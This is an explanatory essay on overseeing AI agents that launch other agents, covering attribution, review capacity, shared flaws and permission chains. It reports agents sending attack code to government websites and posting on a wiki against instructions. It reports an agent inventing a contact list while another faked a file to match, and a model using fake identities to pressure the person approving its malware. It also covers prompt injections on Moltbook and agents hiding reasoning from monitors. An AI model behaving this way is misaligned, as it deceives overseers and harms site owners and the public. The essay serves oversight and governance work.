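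Suppose that, instead of asking the hosting company, the investigators find a daily activity report that also lists the launch. The reporting program copies its entries from the log, so once the log contains the launch request, the report will almost certainly contain it too, whether the agent or an employee was responsible. The report's ratio is therefore about 1, and the probability stays at 77%. If the investigators treated the report as independent evidence and gave it a ratio of 30 as well, they would wrongly raise the odds to 100 to 1, or 99%.

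For two records, A and B, the full rule is

ratio for A and B together = P(A | machine) / P(A | person) × P(B | A, machine) / P(B | A, person)

The second fraction uses the probability of B once A is known. Investigators can multiply separate ratios for A and B only if the records are independent in both cases, meaning that finding one wouldn't change the chance of finding the other.

Records from two different companies can have the same problem. An employee who signed in to the purchasing agent's machine and launched the program from there would produce both the log entry and the hosting company's record. If this was common at the travel company, the 10% in the table would be too low. Raising it to 40% cuts the ratio for the hosting record from 8 to 2 and the final probability from 96% to 87%.

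Investigators need to estimate separately whether anyone authorised the launch. If they are 96% sure that the agent launched the program and think there is a 40% chance that nobody had allowed it to, the probability of an unauthorised launch is only about 38%.

### Tony Robbins's robot dog

*Tony Robbins says his AI agent bought a robot* (The Blaze, July 8, 2026) reports a story that the motivational speaker told on a podcast with the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil. It would be a striking case if it were true. Robbins said his AI agent, Bartok, asked whether he was considering getting a robot, and he replied that he would get one when the right ones were out. Bartok later asked about merging with a robot dog. Two days after that, according to Robbins, a member of his staff texted him that Bartok had bought a Sony robot dog, had it shipped to the house, and was asking for permission to program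 it.

Kurzweil asked where the money had come from. Robbins said his staff had told him that Bartok didn't touch his bank account. He said Bartok made 12 NFTs, unique digital tokens on a blockchain, and sold them to other agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He added that nobody had programmed it to do any of this.

Several records would settle most of the story:

- Sony's or the shop's record of the order, with the account, the time, the delivery address and the method of payment.
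- The blockchain records of the 12 NFTs. If Robbins named the tokens, anyone could look up when someone created them and which wallets bought them.
- A record of how the proceeds became money that the seller would accept.
- Robbins's bank and card statements for the same days, to check whether he or his staff paid.
- Bartok's log, including its instructions, its purchases and the limits on its spending.
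- The messages between Bartok and the staff, which would show whether someone suggested or approved the purchase.

The Blaze reports that Robbins produced none of these, but also that nobody asked him to. Their absence is therefore only weak evidence against his story. Few people would bring a shop receipt to a podcast, even if their story were true. But the story itself isn't strong evidence either, because people also tell stories like this when they have misunderstood something or are exaggerating.

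This account also rests on fewer sources than it seems to. Robbins mentioned a text message about the purchase and an explanation of where the money came from, and both reached him through his staff. The staff may in turn have relied on what Bartok told them, and agents sometimes report doing things they haven't done. If so, Bartok's report, the text and the podcast count as one piece of evidence because they all come from Bartok, much like the travel company's log and its daily report.

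An agent with a payment card can buy a toy, and an agent with a wallet can sell tokens, so some viewers on X went too far in treating the whole story as impossible. The claim that Bartok earned the money from other agents is harder to believe without records. People could also get onto Moltbook, so the buyers may not have been agents, and one of them could even have been somebody on Robbins's staff.

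Even if every detail is true, this is a fairly weak example of commissioning. Sony had probably built the dog already, so Bartok would have been buying a finished robot. Programming the dog to run as a new agent would have been a clearer example, and Bartok reportedly asked permission before doing that. Robbins had said he planned to get a robot at some point. Whether this authorised Bartok to choose one for him depends on its instructions, which Robbins didn't show.

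### The requests to Library and Archives Canada

Investigators had much better evidence about attempted intrusions at Library and Archives Canada, a federal agency, but still couldn't say with confidence whose agents were responsible. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published for Transluce on September 30, reports 899 requests to the agency's collection search on May 28 and June 9. The requests concerned Canadian divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them contained attack code instead of an ordinary search, and the attacks apparently failed.

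The requests came through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch a page when a user asks for it, so the agency's records would probably show the archive and not whoever was using it.

The activity resembled earlier incidents that Transluce had attributed to OpenAI. The agents in those incidents had also used Arquivo.pt, collected obscure data aggressively and probed websites for weaknesses at about the same time. But Cable and colleagues did not think the resemblance was enough to attribute the activity confidently.

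Their caution was sensible, because other companies' agents behave similarly, which makes such tactics less useful for identifying a particular developer. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October case in which models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get past checks on a US Environmental Protection Agency website while working on benchmark tasks. It lists the model and operator as unknown in two other October cases. In one, something had split a program across 42 web addresses to analyse a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner.

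The evidence was better in another case from the same report. On June 17, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website. At one point they tried to get past the site's filters with a basic trick, adding a condition that is always true to a database query, but it failed. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI. Nearly all the tagged requests also matched a question about school bullying from a Google test of web research. The question explains what the agents were trying to do, but agents from any company could have been working on it. The tag is better evidence of who ran them, although anyone could have faked it.

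The strongest attribution concerns agents that used DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki, as a message board, although they were supposed to read the internet but not write to it. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* counts about 18,000 posts. According to Fortune (2026), roughly half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as OpenAIResearcher. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI web addresses came to the site. This timing is better evidence than the names, because a prankster could have picked the names but would have had to know about the visits, or stop at the right moment by luck, to match the timing.

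OpenAI then confirmed that the agents were its own, which gave investigators a known group to compare with other incidents. In their earlier report, Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to link this group to attempted attacks on an Australian health agency and on Data USA, a public data service. They did not make the same direct link for an attempt on the University of New Mexico's digital library.

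The best evidence in the Canadian case would be OpenAI's record of what its agents requested on the two dates, along with any record Arquivo.pt kept of who sent the requests. Matching records would be hard to explain away because different organisations kept them. In Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026), OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and had briefed Canadian officials. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it had no indication of a compromise, but that doesn't address who was responsible. In December, BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says* still referred to the culprit only as an AI system.

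Even a confident attribution would not show that a machine had placed an order. OpenAI's researchers might have launched all the agents themselves, as they launched the group that attacked Hugging Face. To find out whether a machine commissioned the agents, an investigator would need the launch records as well as the web requests.

### When a hired person breaks the trail

The archive was one intermediary between the agents and their target, and a person hired to help build a robot can be another. RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can offer people money for physical jobs. FOX 2 Detroit's *'Can’t predict:' A.I. chatbots gain agency* reports that 450,000 people had signed up and that the work paid an average of $30 an hour in bitcoin. The sign-ups don't show how many people got a job. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, notes that the site discloses little about how it works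 or who funds it, and that some users call it a scam.

An agent can connect to RentAHuman through software and directly post jobs for people, such as taking photographs, tasting food and attending meetings. In one post from February 2026, a client labeled as an AI agent asked for someone to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona, but David could easily have written the post himself. Neither an AI label on the client nor a human name on an ordinary job site proves who placed the order.

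Suppose an agent wants to build the small wheeled robot from the first section without attracting attention. It hires one person to buy motors and post them to a second, who fits them into a printed frame. A third collects the finished robot and leaves it charging in a rented garage.

| Who | What they know | Whose name is on the record |
|---|---|---|
| Motor seller | Someone bought four motors | The first worker |
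| Delivery company | A parcel went to an address | The first and second workers |
| Second worker | Four motors go into a frame | A client's username |
| Garage owner | Someone rented a space | The third worker |
| Job platform | Three jobs and three payments | The client's account |

The seller sees an ordinary customer. The worker who fits the motors may think the frame is for a toy or a camera trolley, and has little reason to ask. The platform is the only party in the table that can connect all three jobs, and the agent could prevent that by using three platforms. An investigator would then have to trace each worker's messages to a client account, get that account's records from the platform, and match the job descriptions to the agent's log. Any of these companies might be in another country or have deleted its records.

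An agent may also pretend to be human. The Associated Press reports that in summer 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a person who was deciding whether to approve its code, which contained malware. If an agent used a fake identity with a hired worker, the worker might honestly testify that a person had ordered the part.

Krook's main concern is crime, where dividing the work has the same effect. In one of his examples, an AI agent splits a terrorist plot into errands such as buying a backpack and hiring storage space. Each errand is legal, and a person who does only one may not know what it is for. Under English law, such a person can be an "innocent agent", someone who unknowingly carries out part of another person's crime. Krook cites an old case in which a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, which she passed to their child, who died. The court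 convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife.

This rule moves responsibility from the person who did the act to the one who arranged it. It works less well when software made the arrangements, because the law doesn't treat an AI system as capable of criminal intent. A court would have to look past the agent to its user and ask what that person wanted. Krook suggests that prompts and chat logs could serve as evidence, and cites the New York Times's lawsuit against Microsoft as precedent for a court ordering people to keep them. He also proposes strict liability for some well-known risks, which would make users responsible without proof that they intended a crime. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the agent belonged to that user.

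Hired workers can sometimes help an investigation because they may have saved messages and photographs, remember an odd request, or know where they delivered a part. A worker's report that the client never phoned and replied within seconds at any hour is only modest evidence of a machine. Many human clients never phone, and a business with staff in several time zones can answer all night.

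## Why a population built by machines is harder to oversee

The travel company had one unexplained program to investigate. A company whose agents launch other agents may have thousands, many of which stop running before anyone asks about them. To oversee them, people have to know what the agents are doing, judge whether they should be doing it, and stop them if not. Five things make this harder. An agent may not be traceable to a responsible person, and there may be more decisions than people can review. Stopping one agent may leave others running, and agents that check one another may share a flaw. Finally, some harm is visible only when looking at the whole population.

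### Who governs the agents

How serious these difficulties are depends on who controls the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the rules that any two interacting agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent and can change or stop any of them. In the second, a federation, several organisations run their own agents under rules they have all accepted. Aviation works this way. A flight from Sydney to Singapore is routine even though it involves two national regulators. In the third, the open internet, agents interact with unfamiliar agents, and no authority can make them all follow the same rules.

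An organisation can leave the first setting without noticing. If a shop builds a service agent for human customers and one of them sends an AI assistant to ask for a refund, the shop's agent is now dealing with an agent the shop doesn't control.

### A faulty agent may lead back to nobody

An investigator who wants to hold someone responsible has to find out which agent caused the harm, and then on whose authority it acted. The first step can fail when several agents use the same account, and the second when an agent that serves forty employees doesn't record which of them requested a task. Sometimes no single agent is at fault, because each one acted reasonably on the information it had and the harm came from their combined actions.

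To trace an agent back to a person, an investigator needs the record of every launch between them. If each record has a 95% chance of surviving in readable form, the investigator can trace an agent that a person launched directly 95% of the time, but an agent ten launches away only 60% of the time. If each record has an 80% chance of surviving, perhaps because the launches cross between companies, the figure for ten launches falls to 11%.

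On Moltbook, the social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or one for every 88, according to Reid and colleagues. This is limited evidence of lost responsibility, because one person may have registered hundreds of agents, and those agents still have an owner. It does show that the number of agents is a poor guide to the number of people behind them.

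Difficulty tracing the cause of an incident also has legal consequences. Under the European Union's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report a serious incident when they can establish a causal link to their system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that this link can be hard to establish when a model, its tools and other companies' systems all contributed to the incident, because each company holds only part of the information.

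Often nobody needs to identify the exact agent that caused a problem. If one company runs every robot in a warehouse, a customer with a broken parcel can complain to the company without knowing which robot dropped it. Being unable to trace a problem to one agent does the most harm when the agents belong to different owners, or when nobody knows who owns them.

### There are more decisions than people can review

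*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) sets out the basic condition for a review that means anything. If V decisions need review in some period, and each takes L minutes to review properly, the reviewers need at least V × L minutes. For N agents that each make r decisions an hour, with a share f going to people,

reviewers needed = N × r × f × L / 60

If a company runs 100 agents that each make 30 decisions an hour, and each review takes two minutes, checking every decision requires 100 reviewers. If only 1% of decisions go to people, one reviewer is enough. If the agents then launch others until there are 1,000, the company needs ten reviewers or has to cut the share reviewed to 0.1%.

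The share of cases that people need to review is hard to predict from a system's accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed human review in 39.2% of cases and the other in 29.6%.

In August 2026, Anthropic's software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them went to a person. If each took 20 minutes to read, which is only a guess, reading all 100,000 would take more than 33,000 hours a week, the work of over 800 full-time reviewers.

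Reviewers who work faster to keep up can make matters worse. In an example with invented numbers, one reviewer has eight hours a day and 5% of the agents' decisions are wrong. A four-minute review catches 80% of errors, and a 24-second review catches 20%.

| What the reviewer does in a day | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews all of 120 decisions, four minutes each | 4.8 | 1.2 |
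| Reviews all of 1,200 decisions, 24 seconds each | 12 | 48 |
| Reviews a random 120 of 1,200, four minutes each | 4.8 | 55.2 |
| Reviews 120 of 1,200 that a filter picked, four minutes each | 33.6 | 26.4 |

The filter in the last row sends 70% of the errors to the reviewer, which makes it by far the best choice at the higher volume. In the second row, the number of errors the reviewer catches rises from about five a day to twelve, while the number missed rises fortyfold. A manager who counts only the caught errors might wrongly conclude that the review had improved.

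Reviewer fatigue makes oversight harder. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards, programs that decide which of a coding agent's actions need a person's approval. One sends the reviewer five actions a day and the other sends five hundred. The second guard produces the worse outcome, because each request uses up attention and makes the reviewer more likely to approve without looking. This result comes from modelling, not from experiments on people.

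*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." A person who approves an agent's actions has to keep its plan in mind, know what it has already done and foresee what each step could cause. After many harmless requests, people stop paying close attention. They also get less practice at the underlying work, so they lose the skill they need to spot mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared for a machine's rare failures as the machine becomes more capable.

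Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers could affect the agents too, because developers often use people's approvals to train models. If reviewers approve whatever sounds confident, training may produce agents that give confident, easily skimmed summaries, which would give reviewers even less reason to look closely. Mitchell and colleagues present this loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

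The evidence cited that people lose skill comes largely from other kinds of automation, users' own reports, and early studies, such as one that measured brain activity in people writing essays with a language model. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a more direct test, in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident but missed defects with no obvious signs, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of particular faults. The test shows that people can oversee agents badly, but not that overseeing agents made them worse at it.

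One reasonable objection is that people may learn when to trust agents, as they adapted to search engines and autocomplete. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for permission to act. That difference is real, but it doesn't rule out such learning.

People may also be able to judge the finished work without following each step. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, who gave their agents fairly small tasks. The developers didn't have to watch the agents in real time, and reviewing the work afterwards was easier than it would be for a large task. Small tasks may still be typical. Pan and others surveyed 86 deployed systems and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

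For larger populations, a company can check a sample, as auditors do. This works well for common faults. If 5% of 100,000 transcripts contain a fault, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them 92% of the time. If only 0.1% contain it, the chance is about 5%. So a hundred agents could be doing something seriously wrong, and the company would probably not find any of them in that week's sample.

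### Stopping one agent leaves its descendants running

If an agent has launched three others on separate machines, and each of those has launched three more, stopping the first leaves twelve running. Whoever stopped it may have no list of the others, which is how orphaned agents arise. Even a complete list soon goes out of date. If the population doubles every hour, a list made at noon covers only an eighth of the agents running at three o'clock.

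Withdrawing a permission can fail in a similar way. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent allowed to spend $20,000. Its company lowers the limit to $10,000 during a days-long negotiation, but the agent checked its limit only at the start and agrees to a price above the new one. The company can't undo the deal by stopping the agent, because the seller now has a commitment to rely on. If the agent had launched helpers with the old limit, the company would have to find them too.

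Gardhouse and colleagues see two weaknesses in the usual emergency measures. A kill switch triggered by particular events works only if someone foresaw those events, and undoing an agent's actions requires a safe earlier state to return to. The first weakness matters less when a person can stop the system by pressing a button. The AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to provide a stop button or something similar, but it doesn't clearly require the companies that use those systems to set up complex oversight. These rules apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

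Known incidents support this difficulty less than the others. OpenAI shut down the service its agents were using, and Spore.fun's developers had a switch that could end any agent. A host that turns off the machines stops parent and child agents together, even if it doesn't know which launched which. But this doesn't stop children running on another company's machines, and it leaves behind whatever the agents made, which later agents may use, as happened at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack.

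### A checker can share the flaw it is looking for

Two people who check each other's work usually have different training and habits, so one may notice what the other missed. But instances of the same model share any fault in its weights, and a successor model may inherit the fault through its training data.

Suppose that every instance of a model is blind to 20% of errors, and that each instance independently misses 30% of the rest. The chance that n checkers all miss an error is

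0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3ⁿ

One checker misses 44% of errors, two related checkers miss 27%, and ten miss just over 20%. Adding more related checkers can never bring the figure below 20%. Two unrelated checkers that each miss 44% would together miss only 19%, so adding one unrelated model would catch more errors than adding any number of related ones.

However, models from different companies aren't fully unrelated. Kim and others found that even separately developed models tend to give the same wrong answers. Models also tend to agree with whatever the others seem to believe, which Reid and colleagues attribute partly to training that rewards agreement with users.

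An error can spread between models from different companies, as happened in mid-2025 in AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage. Four agents were organising an event when one of them, running on OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up. The Claude agent created an empty file with a suitable name instead of reporting that there was no list, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. The four agents searched for it over four days, spending more than eight hours each, while people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error spread despite the models' different weights because all four agents relied on the same shared folder.

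An AI checker can still be useful when it is closely related to the AI it checks. In the Bun port, a Claude instance that saw only the changed code caught a serious memory error that another Claude instance had written. A shared flaw is also easier to study than a thousand different ones, since a tester who finds it in one instance knows to look for it in the others.

### Some patterns appear in nobody's records

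Suppose 500 companies each have a purchasing agent, and all 500 agents react to the same news by ordering six months' supply of a certain chip. Each order looks sensible on its own. Together the orders use up all the chips on the market, but each company's log shows only its own large order.

The best evidence for this kind of effect comes from software much simpler than a language model. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and others. After stations adopted pricing software, profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. Someone checking one station's records would see only a program responding to other stations' prices.

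In simulations by Piatti and others, groups of language models shared a renewable resource such as a fishery or a pasture. In most rounds, they quickly used it up even though a sustainable strategy was available. Each model was pursuing its own task, and no single decision explains the collapse.

Outsiders can sometimes detect what operators can't. Assad and colleagues found the rise in petrol margins without running any of the stations, and Transluce found agents' intrusions in public web records. But an operator may also have all the evidence and not look at it. OpenAI had the Hugging Face group's messages on its own systems but identified its models as responsible only after the attack became public.

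### How the difficulties grow as control is divided

| Difficulty | One organisation | Federation | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing an agent to a principal | It can give every agent an identity and keep every log | Each member keeps its own logs, and someone has to join them up | Many agents have no identity that others can check |
| Reviewing decisions | It can slow its agents to suit its reviewers | A member that slows down may lose business to the others | Nobody can slow the whole population |
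| Stopping descendants | It can stop them all if it knows where they are | It needs the other members' help | Agents may be with a host that won't help |
| Shared flaws | It can find out which models its agents use | Members may not disclose their models | Nobody knows how many agents share a model |
| Patterns across the population | It can see them if someone looks | Members can see them if they pool their data | Outsiders see only what is public |

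The problem of having too many decisions to review varies least between settings, since a single company with 30,000 agents already produces far more decisions than people can read. The difficulty of tracing agents varies most, because a company can require every agent it runs to carry an identity but can't require this of agents run by others.

Coding agents, laboratory agents and the robots in Liuzhou belong mainly to the first setting. The robots should be the easiest to oversee because each is in a known building, where a person can switch it off. But if they all run the same software, one faulty update could affect the whole fleet. The Hugging Face attack also began in the first setting, but its target was another company, which could see the attack without being able to tell who was behind it.

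Federations of agents are still rare. Online marketplaces where sellers use pricing software come close, and Critch's production web would probably begin as something similar. Automatons and many of the agents on Moltbook are meant for the open internet. Over 72 hours on Moltbook, researchers counted 506 attempts to plant instructions in any agent that read a post. If such an instruction spread from agent to agent, each affected company might notice only one odd request in its own logs.

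### Why agents might be easier to oversee than people

Human organisations are also hard to oversee, because employees forget conversations and managers rely on what they hear. Agents are easier to oversee in several ways, though none of these removes every difficulty.

Agents can leave much better records than human staff, because a harness can save every message, tool call and launch. Such records let investigators trace most of the Hugging Face group's messages to the agents that wrote them. But some of the transcripts contained faked results, and Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what drives its actions. If developers penalise agents during training for what a monitor finds in their messages, the agents may also learn to hide it. Good records are most useful inside one organisation that logs everything and prevents its agents from accessing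 the logs. A federation can get much of the same benefit if its members agree to share logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. On the open internet, a company can count only on the records of its own agents.

The number of AI reviewers can also grow with the number of agents. If one reviewing agent can check the work of 50 others, a company that adds 5,000 agents can add 100 reviewers the same day. This helps with the shortage of time but does less about shared flaws if the reviewers run on the same model as the agents. Mitchell and colleagues favour automated checks for properties that don't require judgement. They also mention "guardian agents", which could alert people when their oversight is slipping. But they don't expect better tools alone to be enough, because tools don't address long sessions or reviewers' lack of the right skills. A single organisation can make every action pass through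 an AI reviewer before it takes effect. A federation can do this at shared points, such as a common payment system. On the open internet, each company can check only what its own agents send and receive.

When agents share a model, its developer can correct them all together. It can replace the model behind 10,000 agents overnight, far faster than any company could retrain 10,000 employees. Whether this works depends more on who holds the weights than on where the agents operate. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can correct or withdraw it for every agent that uses it, including an Automaton on the open internet. If the weights are public, old copies can keep running uncorrected. Withdrawing a model also stops every legitimate user's agents at once, so a developer may wait for strong evidence, which may take days to collect.

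The populations known so far have depended on a few hosts. The Hugging Face group needed OpenAI's computers, Automatons need Conway Cloud, and Spore.fun's agents relied on X for the attention that moved their token prices. Within one organisation, the host can usually stop everything. In a federation, the platform can suspend a member's agents. On the open internet, a shutdown works only while the agents stay with hosts willing to act. Reid and colleagues note that no one has set up a way to halt agents across many platforms at once, and that a company that triggered such a halt might lack legal protection for the disruption. A host also has to know which accounts to close, so a population that nobody can trace is hard to shut down even if it depends on only three or four companies.

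### What machine commissioning adds

Most of these difficulties would remain if people launched every agent themselves. A thousand agents started one at a time by people would still produce more decisions than a few reviewers could read. They could also share a flaw or push up prices together. The German pricing programs did not launch anything, and nobody has shown that any agent in the Hugging Face group launched another, although that group caused trouble of nearly every kind.

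Commissioning matters most when someone needs to stop the agents. When a person starts every agent, somebody knew about each one when it began. Once agents start other agents, there may be some that nobody ever knew about, and an investigator has to reconstruct the list from records. Commissioning also adds steps to the trail from an agent back to its principal, and an agent can copy a mistake in its own instructions into every agent it launches.

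Letting agents launch other agents affects review indirectly. A manager who decides to add 500 agents can decide at the same time to hire reviewers or slow the work down. When agents launch others under a standing permission, the population can grow without anyone facing that choice. If each agent launches 1.6 others on average, the tenth generation has about 110 agents for each founder. A review team that stayed the same size would have less than 1% as much time for each tenth-generation agent as it had for each founder, unless the harness limited how many agents could launch.

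## Permissions, records and shutdown that follow each new agent

A limit on launching agents works only if it also applies to the new agents. The same is true of a spending limit, a ban on editing a folder or an instruction to stop on Friday. In OpenAI's October 2026 incident, a monitoring rule became weaker when one agent wrote an order for another. Software outside the model can prevent this by attaching the rule to the new agent, so the rule applies even if the order leaves it out.

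### A child's authority is an overlap

Attenuation is the rule that each step of a delegation chain may narrow authority and never widen it. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives it an exact form:

authority of child = authority of parent ∩ role of child

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of the two. A role is everything an organisation lets a certain kind of agent do in any job. For a number, such as a spending limit, the overlap is the smaller figure. Prohibitions add up instead, so a child has to obey its parent's as well as its own.

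Suppose Priya, an office manager, asks her company's AI assistant to furnish a meeting room by six o'clock on Friday. She lets it search shops, order furniture and electronics, and spend up to $3,000. She also allows at most four new agents for the whole job. The assistant launches a room planner, the planner launches a furniture agent, and the furniture agent launches a purchasing agent. Counting Priya's grant of permissions to the assistant, the chain has four steps.

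| Agent | What its role allows | What it may do in this job |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Search; order furniture, electronics and travel; spend $10,000 | Search; order furniture and electronics; spend $3,000 |
| Room planner | Search; order furniture and electronics; spend $5,000 | Search; order furniture and electronics; spend $3,000 |
| Furniture agent | Search; order furniture; spend $2,000 | Search; order furniture; spend $2,000 |
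| Purchasing agent | Order furniture, electronics and stationery; spend $5,000 | Order furniture; spend $2,000 |

The purchasing agent asks to order eight chairs for $1,200. Chairs are furniture and the price is under $2,000, so the request passes. The agent then asks to order a $600 screen. It has $800 left and its role covers electronics, but the request fails because the furniture agent had no permission to order electronics and so could not pass that permission on. The room planner does have that permission, so it can still get the screen by launching a second purchasing agent directly. That would be the fourth launch, and any further launch for this job would fail.

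An agent and its descendants have to share one spending limit. If the furniture agent instead gave three purchasing agents separate limits of $2,000, they could spend $6,000 in total, even though none had a higher limit than its parent. The software therefore has to charge each order to every agent above the buyer. After the chair order, $800 remains for the furniture agent and its descendants, and $1,800 for the whole job. Muruaga proves that a child agent can never do more damage than its parent could, provided that the child starts with its parent's past use already counted. The proof covers a single line of descent, so it doesn't limit the damage that several siblings can do together.

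In Muruaga's design, a gateway between the agents and their tools calculates the overlap and checks every request. A model can ignore an instruction such as "always ask before deleting", but it can't get past the gateway by writing different text.

Narrow permissions also block some legitimate work. Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks that includes attacks on the agent. The share of tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved the requests that needed approval.

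### Why login standards struggle with longer chains

When someone lets a calendar app read their email, the app usually relies on OAuth, a standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password. The email company issues a token, a piece of data specifying what the app may do and for how long, and the app sends it with each request. An agent can use OAuth in the same way, so the standard covers the step in which Priya gives her assistant access.

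In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) finds that OAuth 2.1 works well for agents within a single "trust domain", such as one company's systems, but may fall short when agents cross between organisations or keep working after the user has left. South also warns that when agents launch sub-agents, they create chains with no clear way to narrow permissions.

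The assistant could give its token to the room planner, but a shop would then be unable to tell the two apart, and the planner would have all the assistant's permissions. Alternatively, a server could issue a new token at each step. An OAuth extension called token exchange allows this and can list the agents involved, but Muruaga points out that it doesn't calculate narrower permissions for each step. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, add that a token's contents stay fixed after it is issued, so the token would not reflect any later cut in Priya's limit.

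Signed delegation tokens let a shop check the whole chain. Each giver writes a grant that names the receiver, the permissions and the expiry, and signs it with a secret cryptographic key. The purchasing agent sends all four grants with its order, and the shop's software checks that:

- every signature is genuine and no grant has expired;
- the receiver of each grant is the giver of the next;
- no grant allows more than the one before it;
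- the first grant comes from a person or company that the shop accepts.

If the purchasing agent changed its limit from $2,000 to $20,000, the signature would no longer match. If the furniture agent signed a new grant for $20,000, the grant would exceed that agent's own limit and fail the third check. The signatures don't show how much of the $2,000 the purchasing agent has already spent, so somebody still has to keep a running total.

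A valid chain doesn't mean the order is sensible either. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that a credential can verify what an agent is but can't guarantee what it will do, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

### Deployed tools, prototypes and paper designs

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes several tools that companies have deployed for identifying agents. Google Cloud gives each agent an identity tied to the environment where it runs, and Alibaba Cloud manages agents' identities. OpenAI signs the web requests of its ChatGPT agent so that websites can check where they came from. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent use limited credentials on a user's behalf.

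Verifying longer chains is still mostly a research topic. In April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues reported that no standard for it had been deployed. Muruaga has built a prototype, and so have Ibrahim and Li of Huawei. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) propose a way to restrict an agent's descendants after something goes wrong, but so far they have only worked through examples on paper.

| Proposal | Status | What it offers | Evidence |
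|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identities and signed web requests | Deployed | Shows which agent or service sent a request | Products in use |
| OAuth and MCP | Deployed | Handles one step of delegation | Products in use |
| Muruaga's gateway | Prototype | Narrows permissions at every step | 99 test cases with chains of two to eight steps |
| Ibrahim and Li's delegation contracts | Prototype | Checks conditions and expiry each time an agent acts | Proofs, and speed tests on artificial data |
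| Khan and Syed's Agent-ZTA | Paper only | Restricts a branch after a warning | Worked examples |

All of Muruaga's 99 chain tests gave the expected result. This is good evidence that the code follows the design, but weaker evidence that it would withstand independent attackers.

Many companies don't even use the tools that are already deployed. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If ten agents share a key, the company can't narrow one agent's permissions without affecting the other nine.

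### What a lineage record would contain

A signed chain shows that an agent had permission to act. A lineage record also has to show where the agent came from. Priya's company might keep this one:

| Field | Entry for the purchasing agent |
|---|---|
| Agent | Its own number, start time and location |
| Creator | The furniture agent's number |
| Principal | Priya, with a copy of her original grant |
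| Specification | The furniture agent's order and the harness settings |
| Model | Name and exact version |
| Permissions | Order furniture; spend up to $2,000; share the job's limit of four launches |
| Expiry | Friday at six o'clock |

Each agent needs its own number because thousands of instances can share a model and an instruction. Casper and Mindermann describe Chinese standards projects that aim to cover identifiers for both an agent's software package and each running instance. For a newly trained model, the record would also need to list the base model and training data, since the new model can inherit traits from either. For a robot, the record would need to include a serial number and an address.

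Naming the principal in every record lets an investigator identify Priya from any one of them. Otherwise, the investigator would have to follow the creators back to her, and a single lost record would break that trail.

Muruaga's prototype doesn't keep lineage records as such, but its log of actions shows how a company could protect them. Each entry includes a hash, a short code calculated from the previous entry:

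hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁)

Here H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone alters an old entry, its hash no longer matches the one in the next entry. Someone could still delete the newest entries unnoticed, unless another organisation holds a copy of the latest hash. The gateway also refuses any action it can't log. For lineage, this would mean refusing to launch an agent without a record.

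Casper and Mindermann give responsibility for keeping the agents' logs consistent to whoever runs the software that coordinates them. This would work for Priya's company, but the owner of an Automaton may not want to keep records at all. The company hosting the Automaton would be more reliable, at least for recording the paying account, the start time and the expiry.

The specification is the most useful field for an investigator and usually the most private. An order to a travel agent could contain a passport number or mention an illness. Casper and Mindermann report Google's warning that attackers can target logs. A shared register could store only a hash of the order while the company kept the text, but the pattern of launches can still reveal private information. If a law firm launches 300 contract-reading agents overnight, a competitor might guess that a merger is coming. Websites could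 also track Priya if her agents always presented the same number. Using a new number for each job would make this harder, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to trace a harmful agent.

Small developers could afford to store the records. If each record takes two kilobytes, 10,000 launches a day would produce about seven gigabytes a year. Managing keys, answering requests for records and connecting to other companies' systems would cost more. South warns that if each vendor creates its own identity system, developers will have to build a separate connection for each one. A rule could exempt agents that stop within minutes and can't spend money or launch other agents, and this would exempt many of the helpers that run tests for coding agents.

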